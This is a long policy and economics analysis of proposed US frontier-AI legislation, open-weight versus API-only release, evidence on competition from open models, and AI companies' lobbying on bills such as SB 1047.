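Suppose a startup downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends 10^22 more adapting it to legal work, an addition of one part in 20,000. The bill counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a broad reading, the startup's version exceeds the threshold, which makes the startup a frontier developer with possible fines of up to $1 million a day. On a narrow reading, only a company's own computing counts, and the startup is far below the threshold. Trahan's summary does not settle which reading is correct. Even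 on the broad reading, the duties are fairly light. Much of the required report consists of facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and only large developers must write a safety framework or hire an auditor.

Suppose a well-funded open-weight developer has spent $3 billion on development in three years and earned $40 million from hosting. It stays in the bottom tier because its revenue is below $50 million. A closed company with the same training budget and $400 million in sales would be in the middle tier, so in this case the thresholds favour the open developer. If its hosting revenue rose to $60 million, the open developer would generally have 90 days to publish a framework, arrange an audit and register, none of which should be hard for a company that can spend $3 billion. It would not need permission to publish the weights of a model it already hosts, but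 it might have to submit a new report, because the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification.

A laboratory inside Meta would get no such advantage, since Meta's own revenue would count.

Anthropic, a leading closed laboratory, would almost certainly be in the top tier. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that it earned more than $11.5 billion in a single quarter and was on course for $65 billion a year. A licensed verifier would have access to its records, staff and systems, and would judge whether its safeguards were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. The listed penalties apply to a company that fails to hire the verifier, cooperate or report, but not to one that rejects the verifier's advice. Later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

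Amodei is right that a law can give the leaders more duties than their challengers, but it is less clear whether those duties would slow the leaders down. If verification cost Anthropic a hypothetical $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of $65 billion in revenue. A cost that small would do little to close or widen the gap between a leader and its rivals.

Regulators could only raise the thresholds. That protects small developers from a regulator who might want to cover more of them, but the compute threshold will still cover more companies over time unless regulators keep raising it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of the later models will be well behind the frontier, but their developers would have to file the same reports.

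### Emergency orders and downloaded copies

All three tiers would be subject to emergency orders, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute in specified ways, such as helping with a weapon or escaping its user's control, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

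A provisional order could be based on a preliminary judgement and last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with fresh findings. The developer could request a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds by any other route, which would give developers clearer protection than they had when the government informally asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

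An order could apply to "particular means or channels of access". The Secretary could therefore impose a temporary API-only mandate on a single model by stopping its developer from offering downloads while allowing it to keep selling access through an API.

The order would achieve much less if the developer had already published the weights. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew of the order and acted in concert with them. A hospital that downloaded the model last year and runs it alone is probably not acting in concert with anyone. The bill extends orders to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of a model, but the government would still need a person it could bind. If the startup in the earlier example counted as a frontier developer, the Secretary could issue a separate order against it. A cloud company that only runs the model would be harder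 to reach because it has trained nothing. Criminals and most foreign users would keep their copies.

If the Secretary suspended a closed model, its developer could cut off every customer that day. The developer of an open model would have to take down the download page and its own paid service, but independent hosts could keep selling the model. The order would take away the open developer's income, and might even send its customers to those hosts, while leaving much of the danger in place. As with mandatory testing, officials would have a reason to act before the weights are public. How much this disadvantages open developers would depend on how often officials found an imminent risk.

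### Small developers that depend on large ones

Exempting small developers does not help them if they build on weights that a large developer is no longer allowed to publish. Zoe Lofgren made this point against SB 1047 in 2024, and it is the main reply to Amodei's argument about thresholds. Suppose the legal startup pays $2 million a year to run its adapted open model, and an equivalent hosted model would cost $5 million. If the open model disappears, the startup would be $2.8 million worse off even with an exemption that saves it $200,000 in audits and paperwork.

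The high cost of training makes this worse. When a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, few exempt companies can train their own frontier model, so permission to publish one is worth little to most of them. The more expensive training becomes, the more these companies depend on weights from the few developers that can afford it. Amodei's premise that AI concentrates power for structural reasons therefore partly supports protecting the supply of open weights. Konwinski also compares AI to concentrated industries such as railroads and oil, and concludes that policy should widen access to AI.

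Training costs are also the same with or without a mandate. They can explain why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead, but not whether a mandate would entrench them. A market with five large developers can still become less competitive if the law stops one or two of them from publishing their model weights.

The rejoinder is weaker if large American companies would keep their best weights private anyway, or if startups can turn to Chinese models. It is also a weak objection to the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer in any tier publish its weights unless an emergency order prevented it. Most of Amodei's defence holds for tiered rules of that kind.

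The argument is weaker as a defence of an API-only mandate. Lawmakers could try to strengthen it by copying the bill's top tier and banning open release only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending. The low-revenue open-weight developer could then keep supplying startups, while Meta could not. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company publishes it, and preventing that would mean removing the exemption that let startups keep their supplier.

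## How much competition open-weight models provide

A ban on publishing weights would hurt the small companies that build on open models, but it would reduce competition more widely only if those models are taking business from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or keeping those companies' prices down. Since 2025 economists have tried to measure both effects. Open models compete hard for routine work. At the top of the market, they had little visible effect on prices before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and K3 was neither cheap nor fast.

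### Where the numbers come from

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from one account. Economists like it because it records the use of both open and closed models, whereas OpenAI cannot see how much its customers use DeepSeek. Nobody counts the requests that companies send to models on their own machines.

OpenRouter is a small and atypical part of the market, though. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts its share of AI sold through APIs at about 1 percent or less. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), while Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry handled 100 trillion in a single quarter. Most OpenRouter customers build apps, nearly half of their tokens go to programming, and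 the data exclude chatbot subscriptions.

The direction of this bias is unclear. Nagle and Yue point out that people who join a marketplace probably like to try alternatives, which would overstate the use of open models. But the data miss every company that runs open models on its own hardware. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's data, partly because it leans towards models that are not available through an API elsewhere.

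A study of 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022 and have lost much of that share since. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of downloads and American developers 15.8 percent. Downloads don't measure how open models fare against closed ones, and some software downloads old models automatically without using them. OpenRouter remains the better guide to prices and the direction of change, but its data don't cover the whole market.

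### Shares of use and shares of revenue

Two papers extend the OpenRouter data into the summer of 2026. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration along the AI supply chain. Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy tracks the leading closed developers in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

| Period | Share of OpenRouter tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
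| January 2025 | Open models: about 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| May to September 2025 | Open models: about 21% on average | Nagle and Yue |
| December 2025 | Open models: 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models: about 66% | Akimitsu |
| July 2026 | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI: 23% | Taboga |

Estimates of open models' share in the summer of 2025 differ. Nagle and Yue's weekly figures range from 15 to 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues write in one place that the share stayed below 30 percent and in another that it reached 45 percent in August. Even 45 percent is well below their share in July 2026.

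The closed developers' weekly traffic on OpenRouter nearly tripled between January and July 2026, from 4.6 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion. Over the same period, all other developers' traffic grew more than fifteenfold, from 2.9 trillion to 44.8 trillion. Some of that added traffic may be work that customers would otherwise have given to Claude or GPT, and some may be work that nobody would have paid for at those models' prices. The totals do not show how much of each there was, and an API-only mandate would protect incumbents only in the first case.

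Open models' share of tokens also overstates their share of revenue. In 2025 they had about 21 percent of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data but 4 percent of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while DeepSeek, the most successful open developer, brought in $76,000. At that summer's average prices, a 66 percent share of tokens would have meant roughly a fifth of the revenue. This estimate is rough, and K3's higher price would raise it, but incumbents could still keep most of the revenue after losing most of the traffic.

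### Who pays more, and for what

An open model costs about 87 percent less than a closed one with the same benchmark score, according to a regression by Demirer and colleagues. The regression covered 152 models and also accounted for each model's age, its developer and how much text it can handle at once. Their 2026 version, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, puts the gap at about 90 percent. Competition among hosts explains much of the gap. In 2025, sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold access to GPT-5.

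Demirer and colleagues also estimated how strongly customers respond when hosts charge different prices for the same open model. Across 32,539 daily observations, a 1 percent lower price was associated with about 1.1 percent more tokens. That is a weak response for an identical product, and part of it comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper hosts. Only open models have enough price variation for this method, so the result describes competition between hosts, not how many Claude customers would leave if Anthropic raised its prices.

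Critics' case against a mandate depends on closed-model prices responding to competition from open-weight models, but closed-model list prices hardly changed in 2025. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9 percent of weeks for closed models and 10.5 percent for open ones. Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the newer model was better. The lowest price for GPT-4-level performance also fell about a thousandfold in two years. But technical progress and rivalry among closed developers could have produced both improvements without competition from open-weight models.

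*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, describes closed models as capturing high-value tasks while open models handle large volumes of lower-value work, and finds that use depends only weakly on price. Demirer and colleagues found that customers used the most capable models for programming and the least capable for translation, where they paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens. In December 2025 the top model scored above 0.7 on a composite benchmark, but nine-tenths of all tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less.

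### The savings that customers passed up

Andreessen Horowitz's figure of $25 billion in possible savings comes from Nagle and Yue. For each closed model in each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on graduate-level science questions and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. Where they found such a model, they calculated what customers would have saved by moving all their use to it.

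The estimated savings ranged from 57 to 80 percent of customers' total spending on OpenRouter, depending on the benchmark and the open model chosen. To extend the result to the whole market, Nagle and Yue used a survey-based estimate that companies would spend $35.1 billion on AI through APIs in 2025. Multiplying this by the median saving of 70.6 percent gives $24.8 billion in savings. Other estimates of the market's size put the savings as high as $48.3 billion. All of these savings figures assume that OpenRouter's customers resemble the rest of the market.

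A less quoted calculation in the same paper comes closer to the effect of a mandate. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models had not existed in 2025 and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more, or 1.0 to 3.5 percent of the market. The increase is small because relatively few people used open models and because closed developers also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

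That calculation assumes the prices of closed models stay fixed, but the critics mainly fear that incumbents would raise them. It also leaves out fine-tuning, use on private machines, and the research that open weights make possible. It predates the 2026 surge, so the figure would probably be larger today.

Nagle and Yue could not determine why customers passed up the $24.8 billion. They found that customers used open models 63 to 88 percent less than closed models with similar prices and benchmark scores. Their possible explanations are that benchmarks may miss qualities such as reliability, that customers can hold a large vendor to a contract, and that some managers wrongly believe using an open model exposes their data to competitors.

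Habit probably matters too. In Microsoft's data, just over half of the firms used a single model in mid-2025, and most of the others used one model for more than 90 percent of their work. Yet customers change models quickly. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of its traffic, and none of them had existed in February. Customers often switched to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one and barely reduced use of GPT-4o or Gemini.

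Companies do switch to open-weight models when the savings are big enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the American companies using Chinese open-weight models. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports their explanation that the models are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairmen regard this use as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Such slow removal would be a form of lock-in, because a company using open weights is free from its supplier's decisions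 but would still have to do the work of replacing a model it has built on.

### How far behind open models are

Open models compete better when they arrive soon after the closed models they imitate. Nagle and Yue, adapting a method from Epoch AI, measured how long open models took to match the best closed model's score. On graduate-level science questions, the lag averaged 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 weeks in the second half and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

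Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to catch up with a closed American model, which suggests a similar gap in 2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The two measurements use different tests, so they cannot show that the gap has stopped shrinking. In both cases, developers can aim their training at well-known benchmarks, and a model that matches a rival's score may still do worse on a customer's own work.

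A three-month lag between open-weight and closed models matters much more to some customers than to others. A company that always wants the best coding model never finds an open equivalent, because closed developers have released a better model by the time an open one catches up. A company summarising customer complaints needs only the performance that the best closed models offered last quarter, and several hosts will be selling that cheaply.

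### What Kimi K3 did to the market

DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, cost $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for a comparable reasoning model. K3 was a different kind of competitor. Taboga's figures, from Artificial Analysis, include the cost of running each model through the same set of tests.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the full test set | Output tokens per second |
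|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

K3 cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used about 130 million output tokens on the tests, compared with 63 million for the median model, so the whole job cost only 29 percent less. It was also the slowest of the six. Buyers willing to accept a somewhat weaker model could already get xAI's Grok 4.5 for about a quarter of K3's cost. If a law had removed K3 that month, customers would have lost a useful option between Grok and the leaders, but they would still have had a cheap one.

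Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms it. If they are right, open competition benefits customers by getting better models released sooner, and studies of list prices would miss that benefit. Moonshot, meanwhile, had to stop accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Such a shortage is a handicap for a company that sells only hosted access, which is all a mandate would allow, whereas published weights let other companies serve the customers it can't.

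Share prices roughly indicate which companies investors expected to suffer. Taboga compared closing prices from shortly before and after each release.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (pre-listing futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-listing futures) | no data | −1.8% |
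| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | no data | −35.1% |

R1 appeared to show that good models needed fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell most. After K3, the largest losses in Taboga's comparison were at two other Chinese laboratories that publish weights. He concludes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were protected by things that model weights alone don't provide: finished products, customers who find switching inconvenient, computing capacity and legal accountability. If he is right, K3 was mainly a threat to other companies challenging the incumbents.

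The evidence is weak, as Taboga acknowledges. Company earnings, a fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran all affected markets in the same three days as K3. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, because neither company had yet listed its shares.

Bond prices are even weaker evidence about competition. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open. Yields on long-term US government bonds typically rose by about 0.1 percentage point around open releases and fell by about as much around closed ones, measured from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. Investors may expect open models to spread growth or borrowing more widely, or the dates may coincide with other news. Björkegren also saw signs that American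 technology shares did worse around open releases, which would bear directly on entrenchment, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually summarise how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each supplier's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score. American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

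In a hypothetical market, three closed developers handle 25, 20 and 15 percent of the tokens, and four open-weight developers handle 10 percent each. The index is 625 + 400 + 225 + (4 × 100) = 1,650, the same as in a market with about six equal suppliers. The table shows how the result changes with the counting method and with a mandate's effect on the open developers.

| Case | Closed developers' shares | Open-weight developers' shares | Index |
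|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate, counted in tokens | 25, 20, 15 | 10 each | 1,650 |
| No mandate, counted in revenue, with closed tokens six times as expensive | 37.5, 30, 22.5 | 2.5 each | 2,838 |
| Open developers keep half their customers by selling hosted access, counted in tokens | 33.3, 26.7, 20 | 5 each | 2,322 |
| Open developers leave the market | 41.7, 33.3, 25 | none | 3,472 |

Removing the open-weight developers more than doubles the index when market share is measured in tokens, but raises it by less than a quarter when share is measured in revenue, because revenue was already concentrated. An API-only mandate would probably raise the index by less than the last row shows, since these developers could still sell hosted services.

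Akimitsu's index for the real market, based on OpenRouter tokens for 20 July 2026, is 1,149, and the largest supplier had 19 percent. These figures suggest healthy competition, although, as with the first row of the table, the index would almost certainly be higher if it were based on revenue. The index for cloud computing, where three companies have 63 percent of the market, is 1,410. Customers who run open models in rented data centres therefore depend on a somewhat more concentrated industry, but one that is still below the antitrust threshold.

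The results are very different by country. Akimitsu scores the concentration of frontier models by national origin at about 5,539, which is more concentrated than an even split between two countries, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models. Chinese open-weight models had two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic, so one American law against using them could remove most of the supply of open-weight models. If four American companies then divided the remaining business equally, the concentration index would be 2,500.

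A concentrated market can still have low prices. Demirer and colleagues calculated a concentration index of nearly 8,000 for translation on OpenRouter, compared with 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, yet translation was among the cheapest uses. A dominant supplier cannot charge much when customers can easily find another model that is good enough.

### When an incumbent chooses to be less open

The data come from a market without a mandate. How a mandate might change that market depends on why developers choose to be open. In the mathematical model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, openness immediately increases use of an incumbent's model, but it also makes it easier for a deployer, the company that adapts the model for its own users, to switch to an entrant later.

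The incumbent sets either a high or a low fee per unit of use and chooses how open to be, on a scale with documentation and API tools near the bottom and downloadable weights near the top. The entrant arrives in the second of two periods and charges the low fee.

If the incumbent also charges the low fee in that period, the deployer stays when

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

where Q₁ is use in the first period, η₁ is the incumbent's openness and k is the strength of the deployer's learning, meaning how far experience with the incumbent's model makes it cheaper to adapt.

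For example, in one of the paper's sets of values, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5, the adaptation cost is 1 and full openness is 1.5. First-period use is then (1 + η₁) × (5 − fee) ÷ 2. The example here also assumes k = 0.2.

- With full openness and the high fee, use is 3.13 and the incumbent earns 7.81. The learning advantage is 0.2 × 3.13 = 0.63, well below 1.5, so the deployer leaves and the incumbent earns nothing more.
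- If the incumbent cuts openness to 0.33, use falls to 1.67 and it earns only 4.17. But 0.2 × 1.67 = 0.33, just enough to keep the deployer. Second-period use is 7.5 at the low fee, which adds 3.75 for a total of 7.92.

Restricting openness is narrowly the most profitable option for the incumbent. Charging the low fee from the start would earn 7.16. The deployer's users are worse off, since second-period use would have been 14.1 with the entrant's model. If learning is weaker (k = 0.1), keeping the deployer earns only 6.79, so the incumbent stays fully open, earns 7.81 and loses the deployer. The basic model assumes that the entrant arrives whatever happens, so restricting openness helps the incumbent keep a customer but doesn't keep a rival out.

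The paper examines a law that requires full openness, so any conclusion drawn from its equations about a law that limits openness is an inference. Such a limit would bind the entrant as well as the incumbent. Suppose the law caps openness at 0.3, to represent an API with good documentation, and learning is weak.

| | Incumbent's openness | Deployer's later choice | Second-period use | Incumbent's total profit |
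|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2, no cap | 0.33 | Incumbent | 7.5 | 7.92 |
| k = 0.1, no cap | 1.50 | Entrant | 14.1 | 7.81 |
| k = 0.1, cap of 0.3 | 0.14 | Incumbent | 3.3 | 5.24 |

Without the cap, the weak-learning incumbent would have opened up and lost its customer. With the cap, it can no longer earn much by being open, so it closes further than the law requires and keeps the customer. The entrant gets no business, and use falls by three-quarters. The cap therefore entrenches the incumbent, but the incumbent earns less than it would without the cap, because in this model openness was its way of increasing use.

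Today's leaders are in a better position than the incumbent in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep the weights of their best models private, so a cap would barely restrict them but would take away something their challengers rely on. The example's numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast of its size. They leave out competing hosts, differences in quality and any price cut by the entrant below the low fee. The incumbent would also find the customer harder to keep if the deployer could carry its experience over to another model.

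### What each kind of rule would take away

A rule that only stopped American developers from publishing frontier weights would currently have little effect on competition at the top of the market. The open models closest to the frontier are Chinese, and American customers could keep using them. The rule would matter more if a company such as Meta were about to publish a model as good as the leaders'. Its main harm to competition is therefore the loss of a future competitor, and studies of past prices can't measure that loss.

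If Congress also banned the use of foreign weights, customers would lose K3 and its successors. The evidence suggests the loss would be moderate. K3 cost about a third less than the closest closed models on the same tests, but closed developers were also competing with one another, and their customers had mostly been willing to pay extra. The ban would entrench the leaders most in areas such as programming, where buyers want a model near the frontier. This effect would grow if open models kept closing the gap or if Moonshot charged less for K3's successors.

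Open models compete hardest on routine work, and a limit on releasing frontier models would barely affect that competition in the short run. Existing weights would stay in circulation, hosts would keep undercutting one another, and Google and others also sell cheap closed models. If the limit used a fixed threshold, its effect would grow each year as more new models crossed it.

A general ban on foreign weights would disrupt routine work the most. It would remove the models behind about two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic, and companies would have to rebuild products around whatever remained. American open models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron could fill some of the gap, as could cheap closed models, so prices would not necessarily return to frontier levels. But OpenAI and Google are incumbents, and they could decide how good to make the free alternatives to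 their own products. The House chairmen's narrower proposal, which covers federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, would leave most commercial customers free to choose their models.

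## What companies' lobbying shows about regulatory capture

If an API-only mandate would shield OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from competition, all three have a reason to lobby for one. Their lobbying only partly fits that motive. OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which could have stopped a developer from releasing the weights of a dangerous model, and Anthropic gave the bill cautious support only after it was amended. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic warned the federal government about open weights, though neither publicly asked for a ban. The companies that fought restrictions also had a financial interest in the outcome.

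### Positions on SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) explained its opposition to California's AI safety bill in a letter to Senator Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies were better equipped to handle the national security questions that frontier models raise. He included the balance between open and closed models among these questions because it involves investment rules and export controls. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols but not to the protocols themselves.

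Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta had the most obvious stake in open release, since people had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times. In a letter quoted by the Washington Examiner, Meta argued that the bill "discourages a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete".

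Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then trying to catch up with the leaders, took the other side. In a post on 26 August, he called the decision "a tough call" but said that California should probably pass the bill (Fortune, 2024). We would not expect this if only market leaders wanted regulation.

Anthropic changed its position on the bill. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written and listed the amendments that would win its support, several of which it got.

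| What Anthropic asked for | Did the final bill include it? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Yes, though another state agency took over some of its powers |
| Delete the rule requiring uniform prices | Yes |
| Let the state act before any harm only in narrow cases | Partly |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever was greater | Partly: the bill used $10 million |
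| Delete customer checks by cloud companies | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | No |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Amodei, who signed the letter, considered the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had wanted.

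These two letters are the best documentary evidence that a leading closed developer influenced the bill, although other companies had asked for some of the same changes. Anthropic benefited directly from the deletion of the pricing rule, which would have applied to it. But none of the changes in the table made it harder to publish weights, and the $10 million threshold protected small companies that modify open models. One part of Anthropic's plan would have been harder on open developers, who have fewer ways to prevent misuse. Under that part, a developer whose safety plan was inadequate would have shared liability for a catastrophe even when someone else had misused the model.

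Anthropic also told Newsom that the bill would be a "feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". The company already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and some competitors did not, so the law might have raised those competitors' costs more than Anthropic's. But Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, even though they had similar policies and would have had much the same advantage.

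### Why a company's position is weak evidence of a rule's effect

Some supporters of SB 1047 thought the big developers' opposition settled whether the bill was designed to benefit them. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, said it proved that critics who saw a plot by big AI companies were "exactly wrong". This is a strong argument about motive, because a company that hoped to use SB 1047 against Llama is unlikely to have written Kwon's letter.

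Incumbents' opposition to a rule is much weaker evidence about its effect on competition than about regulatory capture. Suppose a rule costs an incumbent $100 million a year in audits and legal risk, but brings it $60 million in extra profit by keeping a strong open model off the market. The incumbent would be $40 million a year worse off and would lobby against the rule. If the rule passed anyway, customers would lose the open model and the incumbent would gain an advantage over its open rival. A closed developer might also oppose a state bill because it expects a cheaper federal one, or because it fears that other states will copy the bill.

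A rule can benefit the public even if a company profits from it. Suppose a rule brought an incumbent $60 million and cost it $10 million. The company would gain $50 million and lobby for the rule. If the rule also prevented cyberattacks that would have cost the public an average of $2 billion a year, the public would gain too, even if customers paid somewhat more for AI. Anthropic's profit from a rule is a good reason to check its claims about danger against independent tests, but it does not show whether those claims are true.

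### OpenAI and Anthropic in Washington

The evidence that incumbents wanted to slow their rivals is stronger for 2026. The Trump administration planned to finish its framework for reviewing frontier models by 1 August. The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were quietly lobbying to have lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI submit models for review too. Both were also warning about Chinese open-source models. Some of the rivals wanted the government to concentrate instead on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were the most capable.

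The request about Meta and SpaceXAI had little to do with open weights, because Meta's best model was closed at the time. A review would have delayed Meta and cost it money however it released the model. The warnings about Chinese models come closer to what critics allege. But when Axios asked OpenAI about them, a spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework. The company has not explained how openness would work within that framework. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also lobbied for help against large-scale distillation. Supporters of open weights fear that treating distillation as theft could restrict models whose developers never copied anyone.

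The two companies apparently lost the argument over who should face review, since the August guidelines spared American open models and less capable closed ones. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a pro-Trump political fund, so the company presumably had access to the administration. On the known facts, the companies' attempt to influence the rules largely failed, at least on American models.

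The closed developers also do not always lobby together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators. Axios reported that Anthropic endorsed a version that required regular tests for catastrophic risks and let the state's attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. Anthropic had also endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, citing lessons from SB 1047. In the same post, it called for federal rules but would not wait for them (Anthropic, 2025). SB 53 leaves developers free to publish model weights.

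### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main terms. The Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

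None of these conditions depends on whether the developer publishes the weights, though the reported terms leave open whether another clause treats open models separately. The blocking power could still affect open models differently in practice. Independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, and their findings could again depend on whether they tested models with safeguards on. On the other hand, a slow court case would give a developer time to publish weights before any order.

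The draft would make blocking harder than the FRONTIER Act would, since that bill's emergency orders do not need a court's approval first. Its blocking power is also much milder than the one Anthropic proposed in June. The high bar for blocking would also protect Meta and any other American open developer, so the draft was a strange way for Anthropic to keep open competitors off the market, if that was its aim.

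The terms do look convenient for Anthropic as a company facing regulation. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

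Research on AI lobbying suggests that this kind of influence may be the more common worry. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that industry would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The channel they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss (15 of 17), followed by direct advocacy (13). The interviews show what experts believe rather than how often capture happens, but they give researchers a reason to study conversations that take place before anyone drafts a bill. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies a more visible channel, the public comments that bring evidence to regulators.

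Two other works explain why AI might be prone to capture without showing that it has occurred. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes the risk to rapid change, concentrated resources and officials' dependence on companies for technical knowledge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that groups other than the regulated companies, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, could also press an AI regulator to protect them from competition.

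### What the opponents of restrictions stand to gain

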